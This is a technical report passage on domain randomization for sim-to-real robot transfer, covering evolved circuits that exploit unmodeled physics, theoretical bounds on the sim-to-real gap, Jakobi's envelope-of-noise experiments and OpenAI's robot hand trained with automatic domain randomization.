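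If a search instead ranks designs by their worst score, a single trial without the coupling makes it prefer the honest design, because the exploiting design's worst score falls to 0.60, below the honest design's 0.65. But somebody must arrange that trial, or it must happen by chance. Taking the worst case over $\xi$ alone leaves the exploiting design's worst score at 0.95.

Wider ranges can even help the exploiting design. Suppose they lower the honest design's scores to between 0.55 and 0.85, with a mean of 0.70. The threshold for $q$ then rises from 4/7 to 5/7. The exploiting design's worst score of 0.60 is now also higher than the honest design's worst score of 0.55, even if some trials lack the coupling.

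### Exploits that depend on a varied parameter

The example assumes that the coupling works equally well at every setting of $\xi$. Real exploits may be more sensitive to operating conditions. Thompson's tone discriminator, for instance, made errors when he warmed or cooled the chip outside the temperature range in which the circuit had evolved.

Suppose the coupling works only within a 10-degree band and the engineers test designs at temperatures spread evenly over 40 degrees. The coupling then fails in three quarters of the trials. The design that exploits it averages about 0.69 and loses to the design that doesn't, which scores 0.75. This is a counterexample to the strong form of the claim, because the engineers removed a dependence on an unmodeled effect without knowing the effect exists, just by varying something it depends on.

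The protection may not last, however. The break-even width is about 17 degrees, so if the search later finds a version of the coupling that works over 20 degrees, the exploiting design averages 0.775 and wins again. Randomizing temperature favors designs that tolerate temperature changes, and these can include exploits.

The third premise therefore needs a qualification. Varying $\xi$ penalizes sensitivity to $\xi$, and it penalizes reliance on $z$ only to the extent that this reliance makes the score depend on $\xi$.

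### Three situations that the usual story merges

The fourth premise applies only where the search can encounter the effect. People who retell the circuit experiments often overlook this condition and treat three different situations as one.

| Situation | During training | In use | Can the search exploit it? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator artifact | Present | Absent | Yes | The advantage disappears on the real machine |
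| Real effect, training in simulation | Absent | Present | No | A design that relied on the effect's absence fails on the real machine |
| Real effect, training on hardware | Present | Present until conditions change | Yes | The design fails on another device or in another setting |

All four premises can apply to a simulator artifact, such as an error in the contact solver. This loophole is real, but it lies in the simulator's program rather than in unmodeled physics. A trial on the real robot will usually expose it, because the solver's error doesn't occur on real floors. Randomization is also more likely to close this loophole than the general argument implies, because numerical errors often depend on masses, stiffnesses or time steps that engineers can vary.

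When engineers train in simulation and the effect exists only in the real world, the search cannot exploit it. The fourth premise then does not apply, and the danger is that what the search finds will fail when transferred to the real world.

The search can still exploit the effect's absence, as with the robot leg's deep crouch. The effect is absent from every draw, so the argument about selection still applies. But the real effect need not do any harm. Friction omitted from the model might damp an unwanted vibration, or might matter only in postures that the robot never adopts. When a search on hardware exploits an effect, however, it keeps the design partly because of the benefit that effect provides.

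The evolved circuits are an example of training on hardware. They can keep working as long as the chip, the room and the instruments stay the same, so engineers who test them where they evolved won't find a problem unless they change something.

The claim that some designs will benefit from an unmodeled effect is only a prediction, even on hardware. For this to happen, the effect must be strong enough to change the score, and the search must be able to reach it through small improvements. Half of Layzell's oscillator runs, for example, produced genuine oscillators.

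A design can also profit from an effect without cheating. Thompson's tone discriminator did exactly the task he had set, using an effect that nobody could identify, though it might have stopped working elsewhere. The exploiting design in the worked example gains points without doing the task better, so it is closer to the circuits that apparently amplified radio signals.

### How far the analogy with the circuits survives

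The circuit experiments, especially Layzell's NOT gate, support the premise about selection. The premise also applies to simulators, because it follows from how a search compares scores.

But the circuits are not evidence that a policy trained in a simulator will find loopholes in physics that the simulator lacks. Domain randomization is usually used to train policies in a simulator, so the title's claim is misleading in those cases. The accurate claim is that randomizing $\xi$ may leave a policy unprepared for unmodeled physics.

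The analogy becomes closer again if engineers continue training on the robot itself. It also applies weakly if they train 20 policies in simulation, try each on one robot and keep the best, because this is a small search in the real world and can favor a policy that happens to suit that robot's peculiarities. Elaborate exploits are unlikely, though, because choosing among 20 candidates is much weaker selection than thousands of generations on a chip.

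### The guarantee that Chen and colleagues proved

The best-known theory of domain randomization comes from Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They treat each setting of $\xi$ as a separate Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. They study the sim-to-real gap, which is how far the policy that is best on average over these simulators falls short of the best possible policy for the real world.

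The core of the proof assumes $M$ equally likely simulators and a policy that falls short of the optimum by at most $C$ in each. Domain randomization selects the policy with the best average return, so its average shortfall is also at most $C$. Its shortfalls over all $M$ simulators therefore add up to at most $MC$. Since no shortfall can be negative, none can exceed $MC$. If the real world is one of the $M$ simulators, the policy's shortfall there is also at most $MC$.

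The last step depends on Chen and colleagues' explicit assumption that some member of the family represents the dynamics of the real environment. If the real world is not one of the simulators, its shortfall is not part of the sum, so the bound on the sum does not limit it. In the notation used here, they assume that $z$ makes no difference, or that its consequences exactly match some setting of $\xi$.

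To find a value for $C$, they construct a policy that works out which simulator it is in. If any two simulators differ clearly in at least one state and action, the policy visits the informative states, rules out unlikely candidates and then acts optimally for the one that remains. This requires memory, because a single observation rarely identifies the simulator. If the simulators may be nearly alike, Chen and colleagues use a different construction and obtain

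$$\text{Gap} = O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right)$$

$H$ is the number of steps in a trial, and $O$ hides a constant factor. The diameter $D$ bounds the average number of steps a suitable policy needs to get from any state to any other. The worst possible gap grows in proportion to $H$, while this bound grows roughly with $\sqrt{H}$, so the gap per step shrinks as trials get longer. It has also been proved that no policy can do better than order $\sqrt{DMH}$ in every such family.

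The bound is often too loose to be useful. With ten simulators, a diameter of ten steps and a hidden constant of 1, it drops below the worst possible gap only after about 1.7 million steps, or more than nine hours of uninterrupted operation at 50 steps per second. The bound also assumes a finite diameter, which excludes irreversible accidents. For example, a robot that has stripped its gears cannot return to its earlier states. Chen and colleagues show that without a finite diameter, the gap can be of order $H$.

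Real parameters usually vary continuously, so the chance of drawing the exact real system is zero. For this case, they define $p_\varepsilon$ as the probability of drawing a simulator within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the real one, and they prove that

$$\text{Gap} \le \frac{C}{p_\varepsilon} + L\varepsilon$$

where $L$ measures how quickly the policy's return changes with distance. If 1% of draws come close enough, the first term is $100\,C$. The engineers in *Crossing the Gap* randomized at least 31 parameters. If "close" required every one of these to fall within the right tenth of its range, independent uniform draws would succeed once in $10^{31}$ attempts. Most parameters probably matter much less than that, but the calculation shows why covering the real system in principle does not guarantee a useful bound. Widening the ranges generally makes $p_\varepsilon$ smaller.

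The formula also suggests that the real system might only need to be near the family. If no simulator comes within $\varepsilon$ of it, then $p_\varepsilon$ is zero and the bound is infinite. If some do, the extra error might be modest. Chen and colleagues assume from the start that the real system belongs to the family, so they do not prove this for a system outside it.

Memory that helps a policy within the family of randomized simulations it trained on may be less useful outside it. A policy that identifies its environment by elimination picks the best candidate on its list, even if every candidate is wrong. According to *World Translation* (2026), a paper on narrowing the reality gap with recorded data, most methods that learn a system's dynamics similarly assume that the history of observations reveals the hidden factors.

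### Do later results drop the assumption?

Fujinami and colleagues keep this premise in their study of the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus noise, and the cost is a sum of squares. They first estimate the system's coefficients from $N$ experiments, then draw random systems from a region around the estimate that very probably contains the true coefficients. The resulting controller's excess cost falls in proportion to $1/N$, which matches the best possible rate up to a constant factor.

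The result is about using data efficiently when the model has the right form. Fujinami and colleagues acknowledge that their setting "imposes a realizability condition", meaning that some choice of coefficients describes the real system, and they leave other cases to future work. But they consider robustness to a wrong model a key explanation for domain randomization's success in robotics, so on their view much of the method's practical value comes from cases their theorem doesn't cover.

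*On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) shows that, for the same control problem and with suitable settings, an algorithm that draws new systems at every update converges to the best controller for the randomized objective. The algorithm also produces better and more consistent controllers than training on a fixed set of draws. But the controller it converges to is the best on average over the distribution, and it can still perform poorly on a system outside that distribution.

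Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, begin with the assumption and later relax it. They fit $p(\xi)$ to recordings from the real system by choosing the distribution that makes the recorded transitions most probable. If the real system belongs to the family and the recordings are informative enough to identify it, the fitted distribution shrinks to the true parameter values as the data grow. Eventually no randomization remains, which is harmless when the model is right. If the model is wrong and the fitted distribution is still narrow, the policy loses whatever incidental protection a wide spread would have given it.

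In an appendix, they let the real system lie outside the family. They then prove that

$$\text{Gap}_{\text{real}} \le \text{Gap}_{\text{fitted}} + 2H^2\Delta$$

The first term on the right is the policy's shortfall in the fitted simulator, which training can reduce. $\Delta$ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities of what happens next in the real system and in the fitted simulator. (The theorem has a factor of 4, but the proof gives 2.) More data cannot remove the part of $\Delta$ that comes from physics missing from the model.

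This guarantee covers unmodeled effects, but it is weak. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the gap over a 100-step trial is already at most 100, and the bound improves on this only if $\Delta$ is below half a percent. If both systems are deterministic and differ in even one next state, $\Delta$ equals 1, whether the difference is a millimeter or a meter.

Fickinger and colleagues write that the penalty converges to the lowest approximation error the family can achieve. This seems too optimistic, because their fitting method averages over recorded transitions, while $\Delta$ is a worst case over all states and actions. An engineer might record the robot leg walking gently and find a joint friction value that approximates the cable's effect well in those postures. Training could then settle on a deep crouch, where the approximation is poor and nothing was recorded.

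Closeness to the real system is also not enough when a design must respect a hard limit. *SPiDR* (2025), which proposes a safer transfer method, gives an example where every simulator is arbitrarily close to the real environment. In this example, domain randomization always chooses the action with the higher reward, whatever the training distribution, but that action breaks the cost limit in the real environment, where only the other action is safe. A small modeling error may reduce average reward only slightly and still push a design over a limit.

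Any guarantee against arbitrary changes in dynamics requires a tradeoff. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study imitation learning, in which a policy copies an expert's recorded actions. If the new environment leads to states that never occurred in training, even unlimited training data cannot determine what the expert would do there. Their algorithm therefore compares the policy with a small set of others that also fit the training data, and stops it at the first disagreement.

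For deterministic policies, Goel and colleagues prove that this method rarely stops in the training environment and does almost as well as the expert before it stops in the new one. The method does not assume that the new dynamics resemble the old. It needs recordings of the states the expert visits in the new environment, but not of the expert's actions. The guarantee only compares the policy with the expert, so if the expert's way of crouching fails on a leg with cable friction, a policy that copies it perfectly will also fall over, even though it meets the guarantee.

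## Using noise to make a controller ignore what is not modeled

The guarantee that Chen and colleagues proved requires a simulator that matches the real system. More than twenty years earlier, Nick Jakobi, a doctoral student at the University of Sussex, had argued that engineers could do without one. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997), he claimed that if engineers randomize a simulation in the right way, "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete" it is, and controllers that score well in it on every trial will still work on the real robot.

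Domain randomization usually aims to include the real world among the simulated ones. Jakobi also wanted randomness to make most parts of the simulation so unreliable that the best controllers would ignore them. Errors in those parts would then do no harm.

### Too little noise and too much

The proposal grew out of an earlier experiment. Sussex roboticists had suggested that making a simulation noisier than the real robot might mask the simulation's errors. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995) with a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. Its eight infrared sensors can either detect nearby objects or measure the surrounding light. The team built a detailed simulation from measurements of the robot and evolved neural networks in it for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving toward a desk lamp.

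They ran the search without noise, with noise at the level they had measured, and with twice that level. Each combination of task and noise level got five runs, 30 in all. They then loaded the evolved networks onto the real robot and judged, out of ten, how closely its behavior matched the simulation. The averages were:

| Task | No noise | Measured noise | Doubled noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
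| Driving toward the lamp | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise gave the closest match on both tasks. But each figure averages only five subjective scores, and Jakobi and colleagues called the support for the blurring idea inconclusive. A close match also didn't guarantee success, since one light seeker scored ten for its match but only five for how well it did the task in simulation.

A network evolved without noise avoided obstacles by turning exactly 90 degrees each time, which took it around the simulated arena indefinitely with a good score. The real robot never turned exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off this circuit and ran into things because the network was blind on one side.

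A light seeker evolved with doubled noise failed for the opposite reason. It used one light sensor on each side, each driving the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp directly, the light reached both sensors too weakly to drive both wheels at once. In simulation, the exaggerated noise occasionally pushed both readings high enough together, and the robot moved forward. The real robot, which had less noise, jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

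Noise injection can create a loophole as well as close one, because the extra noise can become a simulator artifact. In this case, individual readings were random, but the amount of noise was the same in every trial, so the search could produce a controller that needed the noise.

### The base set and everything else

Jakobi concluded that the randomness has to change from trial to trial. Sensors should still be noisy within a trial, as real ones are, but the noise level should be chosen at random for each trial. Each part of a simulation belongs to one of two groups, which determine how much it should vary.

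The base set consists of the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the designer models because the behavior needs them, such as how an infrared sensor responds to a wall. The implementation aspects are everything else in the simulation that a controller could come to depend on. They have no basis in reality, but the program needs values for them to run.

Suppose a designer knows that a sensor pointed in a certain direction returns a value between 0 and 13, but not how the values are distributed within that range. The range belongs to the base set. If the program always returns 7, the 7 is an implementation aspect, and a controller could evolve to rely on it.

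In the earlier notation, this splits $\xi$ into two lists. Let $b$ describe how the base set behaves and let $m$ fix the implementation aspects, so that a design's score is $J(\theta, b, m)$. Jakobi calls a controller "base set exclusive" if it depends on the base set alone:

$$J(\theta, b, m) = J(\theta, b, m') \quad \text{for all } m \text{ and } m'$$

He calls it "base set robust" if it still does the task when the real base set differs somewhat from the modeled one. If $B$ is the range of base sets the controller tolerates and $b^*$ is the real one, this means that $b^*$ lies in $B$. A controller with both properties should work on the real robot, because its behavior does not depend on $m$ and it tolerates the error in $b$.

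To produce the first property, the designer varies every implementation aspect drastically between trials and scores each candidate on several trials. A controller that depends on one of these aspects will do well in some trials and badly in others, so it loses to a controller that does well in all of them. To produce the second property, the designer varies the base set less, by an amount based on an estimate of how inaccurate the model is.

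The variation in $m$ has to be thorough. An exploit that works in one draw out of three has about a 1 in 59,000 chance of working in all ten independent trials, while one that works in nine draws out of ten has a 35% chance. Jakobi adds that the different versions of an aspect should have nothing in common, since a controller could rely on whatever they share, though he admits that this is hard to ensure in practice. He argues that with enough variation, controllers will evolve to ignore an aspect much more easily than they will evolve a reliable use for it.

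A very inaccurate simulation needs a lot of variation, and the search may then fail to find any controller that does well on every trial. In that case, the engineers at least learn about the problem before they put a controller on a robot.

### A maze without a junction

In the first test, a Khepera robot drove down a corridor past a lamp that shone from the left or the right. The corridor ended in a T-junction, where the robot had to turn toward the side the lamp had been on. The simulation was about 300 lines of code with two small tables of numbers. Its base set had three members: how the robot moves in response to motor commands, how the infrared sensors respond to a long straight wall, and how the light sensors respond to a bright lamp.

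The simulation did not contain a junction. When the simulated robot reached the end of the corridor, the program turned it 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of a second straight corridor, facing the wall. The view ahead and to the sides was then the same as in a real T-maze. But the wall behind the robot was continuous, whereas the real maze has an opening there. Jakobi therefore treated the sensor readings from that stretch of wall as an implementation aspect. He made them very high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest, so a controller that used them would have been unreliable.

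For each trial, he also drew a new corridor width (between 13 and 23 cm), corridor length, starting angle and length of the lit section. To vary the base set, he gave the wheels random speed errors that lasted the whole trial and changed the constants that govern the infrared sensors.

Good networks consistently evolved within about 1,000 generations. This took four hours of computing, while the same number of trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi loaded one network onto the Khepera and ran it 60 times in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. It turned the correct way every time, even though the narrowest corridor was outside the range it had evolved in. Sixty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%. He did not test any networks evolved without the randomization, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how much the randomization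 contributed.

### Telling a triangle from a square

In the second test, a motorized frame moved a camera around a small arena as if it were on a wheeled robot. One of the arena's black walls had a white paper triangle and a white paper square, and the robot had to drive to the triangle.

Other Sussex researchers had already evolved controllers for this task on the physical machine, which took about 36 hours. These controllers worked roughly 80% of the time under particular lighting, but they had evolved to depend on steady light. They failed if someone opened the blinds during the day, and they failed completely when the group later hung up "disco lights", lamps that flashed at different rates.

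Jakobi put only one visual fact in his base set. On a brightness scale from 0 to 15, pixels showing a white shape read at least 14, and pixels showing the black wall read at most 13. Depending on the trial, the values within these ranges changed over time, changed as the robot turned, or stayed constant. Pixels that showed the floor or ceiling could take any value. To vary the base set, he shifted the camera's angle, moved the corners of the shapes by up to 5 cm and changed how quickly the robot responded to motor commands.

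After nearly 6,000 generations, he tested one network on the real machine with the disco lights on. It reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials. In three of the five failures, the robot started at the point farthest from the triangle and ran out of time. The fourth had no clear explanation. The fifth happened while someone was polishing the frame's rails and Jakobi's body was blocking some of the light.

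This result is much better than the earlier 80%, despite harder conditions, but the two experiments differed in more than the randomization. He had started with the original type of network and genetic algorithm, which repeatedly failed to produce a reliable controller, so he replaced both. Some of the improvement may come from the new networks. He also had to restart the test several times because the machinery jammed or the software crashed.

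Others soon used the method. *Blurred Vision* (1998) describes a football-playing robot whose vision-based behavior transferred from a minimal simulation, Jakobi's term for a simulation that models only a small base set. Seth, in *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity* (1998), made the comparison that the maze experiment lacked. His simulated Khepera had to return regularly to a charging area with a black floor and a lamp beside it. He evolved some controllers with a lot of noise within and between trials, and others with very little noise within trials and none between them.

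The high-noise controllers worked on a real Khepera, but the low-noise ones did not transfer effectively. The low-noise robots had evolved to drive straight and turn at walls, which brought them back to the charger often enough in an arena that never changed. The high-noise robots responded to the lamp and the floor. When Seth removed the walls in simulation, the low-noise robot he tested reached the charger only once in a series of runs, while its high-noise counterpart reached it far more often. This fits the premise that a search can produce controllers that rely on whatever stays constant. But Seth changed both kinds of noise together, so the experiment cannot show that variation between trials caused the difference.

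### Which premises the method defeats

Many implementation aspects are simulator artifacts, and for these Jakobi has a good answer to the argument. The first premise is that randomization can vary only what the model contains, but these artifacts are already in the model, so a designer who identifies one can make it an entry in $\xi$. The artifact then varies across draws, so the second premise fails. The third premise now helps the designer, because selection penalizes reliance on something that varies.

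In the previous section's worked example, the honest design won on average once the coupling was missing from more than 4/7 of the trials. A designer who knows about an artifact can remove it from enough trials to get this result. Randomization can therefore close loopholes that come from artifacts the designer can identify and vary.

Jakobi considers identifying them the most difficult part, because they are often subtle by-products of how someone wrote the simulation. This is easier in a small simulation, where an engineer can read 300 lines of code and check whether each number has a basis in reality. A full physics engine is much harder to check this way, and a solver error that nobody suspects will remain in every trial.

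### When something disturbs the base set

The second condition assumes, much as Chen and colleagues did, that the real base set $b^*$ lies within the range $B$ that the controller tolerates. Jakobi suggests that designers choose the amount of variation based on how inaccurate they think the model is, and he thinks they will rarely have no idea at all. That is reasonable for errors they know about, but their estimate won't include errors they are unaware of.

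This also weakens the claim that inaccuracy does not matter. The claim holds only if the designer has included enough variation, and the only way to check that is to try the controller on the robot. Jakobi presents the hypothesis as a method to judge by its usefulness, not as a single statement that a test could refute.

His camera robot shows how an unmodeled effect can still fall within the range. The frame's rollers slid when they should have rolled, friction differed from place to place, and slack in the drive belts could absorb rapid commands. The simulation contained no rollers or belts, but varying the momentum and wheel speeds was apparently enough, because the missing effects had consequences similar to those of varying entries in $\xi$.

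The trial with the blocked light may show the opposite. White paper reads 14 or more only while enough light falls on it. In the shadow, the triangle may have read below 14, which would have made the one visual fact in the base set false. Training had made the controller tolerate black walls of any brightness up to 13, but apart from slight pixel noise, no training trial had contained a dim triangle. This explanation is a guess, because there was only one failure and Jakobi reports only that it coincided with the blocked light.

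The robot leg with the cable has the same weakness. Its controller must rely on the motor's pull reaching the knee, so the base set has to include that interaction. Cable friction changes that interaction, so making the controller ignore everything else gives no protection.

Digital engineers handle a similar problem by changing the device itself. They use clocks and other safeguards, which Thompson and colleagues recommended dropping, to suppress unmodeled behavior on the real chip. Randomizing a simulation changes only which controller the search selects, not the physics of the real robot.

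### What a restricted controller cannot use

If a controller must rely only on a chosen base set, evolution cannot discover anything useful outside it. Jakobi acknowledges this limitation and cites Thompson's tone discriminator as a beautiful example of the kind of evolution his method rules out. For the camera robot, the loss was probably small, since the floor and ceiling contain no information about triangles.

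The loss can be larger in electronics. Thompson and colleagues evolved a circuit on real hardware that steered a robot away from walls. The circuit turned sonar echoes directly into motor pulses using only 32 bits of memory and a few flip-flops, which each store one bit. They attribute this efficiency partly to evolving a physical circuit and partly to letting evolution control its timing. A simulation whose base set was clocked logic would have excluded much of that freedom.

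Jakobi also sees an advantage in the restriction. He retells a well-known story about a military neural network that seemed to recognize tanks in photographs, but had only learned to tell morning from afternoon because all the tank pictures were taken in the morning. He writes that such a network could not evolve in a minimal simulation. That holds only if the designer varies the lighting independently of the tanks. A network evolved in a simulation that always put tanks in morning light could make the same mistake, although whoever wrote the program would at least have to choose the lighting.

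In *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998), Jakobi restricted a controller without randomizing the model at all. The robot had eight legs and 16 motors, and simulating leg collisions or the belly dragging on the ground would have been very hard. He modeled only the physics of proper walking and designed the score so that the best controllers would stay within what he had modeled. For example, a raised leg in his model still pushed the robot along slightly, but a controller scored best if it lifted any leg moving in the wrong direction as high as possible, which made this error almost irrelevant.

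Jakobi reports that the evolved controllers worked on the real robot, but gives no measurements of its movements. An engineer could apply the same idea to the robot leg by penalizing deep crouches, where the cable loses the most pull, but she would first have to know that the model is inaccurate there. Jakobi concedes that for many robots, the physics needed for success may not be "obvious ahead of time".

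### Candidates scored in the real world

None of this helps directly when a search tests its candidates on hardware. There is no simulator, so the designer has no simulator artifacts to make unreliable, and every influence in the room is real. A candidate that uses one of these influences really does score better, so the fourth premise still holds.

Engineers can copy the method by physically varying whatever they do not want a design to use, and the second premise then fails for those influences. The disco lights varied the lighting in this way, although when Jakobi wrote, nobody had yet evolved a controller on the physical machine that could cope with them. Hidden influences are much harder to find in a laboratory than in a short program, because nobody has a complete list of what the laboratory contains. The Sussex group knew to vary the lights because a camera obviously depends on them,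 but Layzell had no comparable reason to suspect his oscilloscope.

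## What randomization has achieved on real robots

Jakobi's simulations were small enough for one person to check line by line. Twenty years later, roboticists returned to randomization on a far larger scale, using general-purpose physics engines and much larger neural networks. Their results are the best evidence against this report's claim, because some of their robots coped with conditions that no simulator had included.

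### Images before motion

Randomization had an early success in vision in 2017, when Josh Tobin and colleagues used a network trained on randomized synthetic images to locate real objects, a result that Gao and colleagues still cite as their example of the method. Xue Bin Peng and colleagues soon applied randomization to a robot's dynamics.

In a later OpenAI project, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) measured how much randomization helps with vision. They trained a network to estimate a cube's position and orientation from three camera images, using only rendered images with varied lighting, camera positions, materials and backgrounds. The network's average orientation error was 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 degrees on real ones. A network trained without the randomization did better in simulation, at 4.0 degrees, but its error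 on real images was 128.8 degrees, about the same as the 126 degrees expected from random guessing.

Randomization suits images well. The color of the background is unrelated to where the cube is, so a network can learn to ignore it, as Jakobi's camera robot ignored the floor. But a robot hand can't ignore friction, because the right movement depends on how much friction there is.

### A hand that stopped working after an upgrade

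*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes OpenAI's first hand policy, which was trained only in simulation and used a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a series of requested orientations. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took too long or reached 50 orientations in a row, and the real hand averaged 18.8. The paper credits extensive randomization, large-scale training, a policy with memory and "a choice of sensing modalities which can be modelled in the simulator". The team avoided some unmodeled effects by choosing sensors that the simulator could represent.

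A year later, Akkaya and colleagues ran the same policy again and it averaged only 4.0. They had since extended the rubber on the fingertips, enlarged a pulley in the wrist, rerouted some cables and upgraded the parts that keep the tendons tight. They suggest that changes to the physical setup and to the simulator explain the drop, but the policy had not changed, so a new simulator could not have affected its score on the real hand. With only ten trials, luck may have played some part, though the drop is large. Training on carefully chosen ranges apparently did not make the policy robust to what looks like routine maintenance.

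### Letting the ranges grow

The team's answer was automatic domain randomization, which sets the ranges according to how well the policy is doing. Training starts in a single simulator calibrated to the real hand, so every range has zero width. The algorithm then repeatedly picks one parameter, fixes it at the upper or lower end of its range, draws the others at random and runs the policy. Once it has enough results for that end of the range, it averages them. If the policy did well, the algorithm moves the end outward by a fixed step, and if the policy did badly, it moves the end inward. The overall breadth of the randomization is the average logarithm of the range widths:

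$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, and $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the two ends of the range for parameter $i$.

The table gives the average number of block orientations, out of a possible 50, that Akkaya and colleagues report.

| Policy | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original tests | 43.4 | 18.8 |
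| 2018 policy, upgraded hand | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| New policy, hand-chosen ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The two new policies with equal training time give the clearest comparison, because they differed only in how the ranges were set. The automatic ranges were on average at least 1.6 times as wide, and the policy trained on them did about five times as well on the real hand. It did slightly worse in simulation, so engineers choosing by simulated score would have picked the policy that did worse on the real hand. The further rise to 32.0 is harder to interpret, because that policy had both wider ranges and much more training.

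The Rubik's Cube was harder. A conventional program worked out the moves, so the hand only had to turn faces and flip the cube. The test sequence had 43 of these steps. With hand-chosen ranges, the policy completed 1.8 steps on average, while the best policy with automatic ranges completed 26.8. That policy finished the sequence in two of ten trials and got at least halfway in six. OpenAI's public announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), reports these as success rates of 20% and 60%. Both rates come from a cube with built-in sensors that reported its face angles. When the cameras had to estimate those angles too, the hand got halfway in two trials and never finished.

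### What the engineers added to the model

The hand worked partly because of wide ranges and partly because the simulator was made more accurate. In the 2018 simulator, the two outer joints of each finger moved by roughly the same amount. In the real hand, the joint nearer the palm bends first, and each joint's movement depends on the current position of both. Akkaya and colleagues addressed this error by adding a tendon and pulleys to the simulated fingers rather than by widening a range. They fitted the new parameters to recordings of the real hand and report that this improved performance significantly. They also wrote code for delays and for slack in the motors, which their physics engine did not model.

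*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, the paper that introduced automatic domain randomization (ADR), accepted from the start that if an effect is not in the model, "ADR cannot randomize" it, which is the first premise of the argument. To compensate for effects still missing from the simulation, the paper also applied random forces to the simulated hand and cube and made random changes to the motor commands.

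A real Rubik's Cube is slightly elastic, and the researchers tried adding springs to the simulated one. The springs turned out to be unnecessary because a simplification in the physics engine's contact solver already lets solid pieces overlap a little under pressure, which happened to have much the same effect as the missing elasticity.

### The glove and the tied fingers

The team then disturbed the real hand while it worked on the cube. They put a rubber glove on it, strapped several fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. Training had included none of these disturbances. The hand could still turn faces and flip the cube under all of them, though OpenAI says it did not perform at its best.

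These tests show that a randomized policy need not fail when it meets something outside its simulator, but most of the disturbances resemble something that varied in training. A glove changes the friction and shape of the fingers, and the simulator had varied the friction of the hand and the size and position of its parts. Poking the cube pushes it around, as the random forces in training had. The blanket mostly tested the vision network.

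Strapping fingers together, by contrast, makes one finger's movement restrict another's, and no parameter on the team's list does that. Training varied the range and stiffness of individual joints, which may have taught the policy to cope when a finger did not go where it should. Even so, this is probably the best example of a policy trained with randomization tolerating an effect that none of its simulators could produce.

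Akkaya and colleagues did not count successes in these tests, so how well the policy tolerated the straps is unknown. They also report no such test of the policy trained with hand-chosen ranges, so the wide ranges, the random forces or the policy's memory could each explain the tolerance. Losing the free use of two fingers may also matter little to a hand that has five.

### Learning the dynamics while acting

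Akkaya and colleagues think memory is the main reason. Their policy is a recurrent network, so although its weights stay fixed during a trial, it carries an internal state that can record how the hand and cube have responded so far. If the randomization ranges are wide enough, the network is too small to memorize a separate solution for every simulator, and no single way of moving works in all of them. The best remaining strategy is to infer the current simulator's properties and adjust to them.

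They tested this in 10,000 simulated trials of 50 cube flips. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When they erased the network's memory after the tenth flip, the next flip took longer again. Changing all the parameters mid-trial also slowed the policy and made it drop the cube more often until it readjusted. They timed only the trials that reached all 50 flips, so that the average couldn't improve just because trials in hard simulators ended early.

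They also trained a small second network to predict from the policy's memory whether a parameter was above or below its average. At the start of a trial, its predictions were no better than chance. Within about ten seconds, it was right more than 80% of the time for the cube's size but only 50 to 60% for its mass, which matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly.

This is good evidence that the policy learns about its surroundings as it acts. However, size, mass and everything else that changed when the parameters were redrawn are entries in $\xi$. The one test that went beyond these parameters locked a random joint partway through. Failures jumped and then gradually became rarer, but the policy never did quite as well as when the joint had been locked from the beginning. The team suggests that the policy's memory may already have formed a representation of the hand that was hard to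 revise.

In the cable-driven robot leg, a policy with memory would detect that the leg pushes off weakly in a crouch. None of its training simulations included cable friction, so the closest match might be a heavy leg, and the policy would push harder. This works in the crouch, but as the leg straightens, the cable transmits more of the motor's pull and the extra effort becomes too much. A policy that updated its estimate fast enough could adjust, but the leg's mass stayed fixed throughout each training trial, so training did little to teach it to update that fast.

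Real robots seem to benefit from this kind of misreading. Gao and colleagues describe a method called rapid motor adaptation, in which a module infers the current conditions from recent movements and passes its estimate to a walking policy. On a real four-legged robot, the method adjusted to terrain, payload and wear. Simulators rarely model wear, but a worn joint probably moves much like one with different friction or a weaker motor.

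### Do the surveys disagree?

Two claims about randomization conflict mostly in their wording. In 2025, Aljalbout and colleagues wrote that randomization can reduce all kinds of reality gaps, and in 2026, Gao and colleagues wrote that it does not cover unmodeled contact or execution effects.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, which is how much a policy's expected return $J$ differs between simulation and reality:

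$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left|J_{\text{sim}} - J_{\text{real}}\right|$$

Some methods reduce the reality gap by improving the simulator, and others overcome it by making the policy tolerate the difference. The survey puts randomization in the second group, which by the survey's definition leaves the gap unchanged. Its side note about reducing all kinds of gaps makes sense only if it refers to the performance gap.

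Both surveys can be right. Gao and colleagues describe what the training conditions include, and a policy may still tolerate an effect that is missing from all of them, as happened with the strapped fingers. The surveys also give similar practical advice. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend starting with a simulation that represents every variable relevant to the task, and both groups recommend testing on the real robot.

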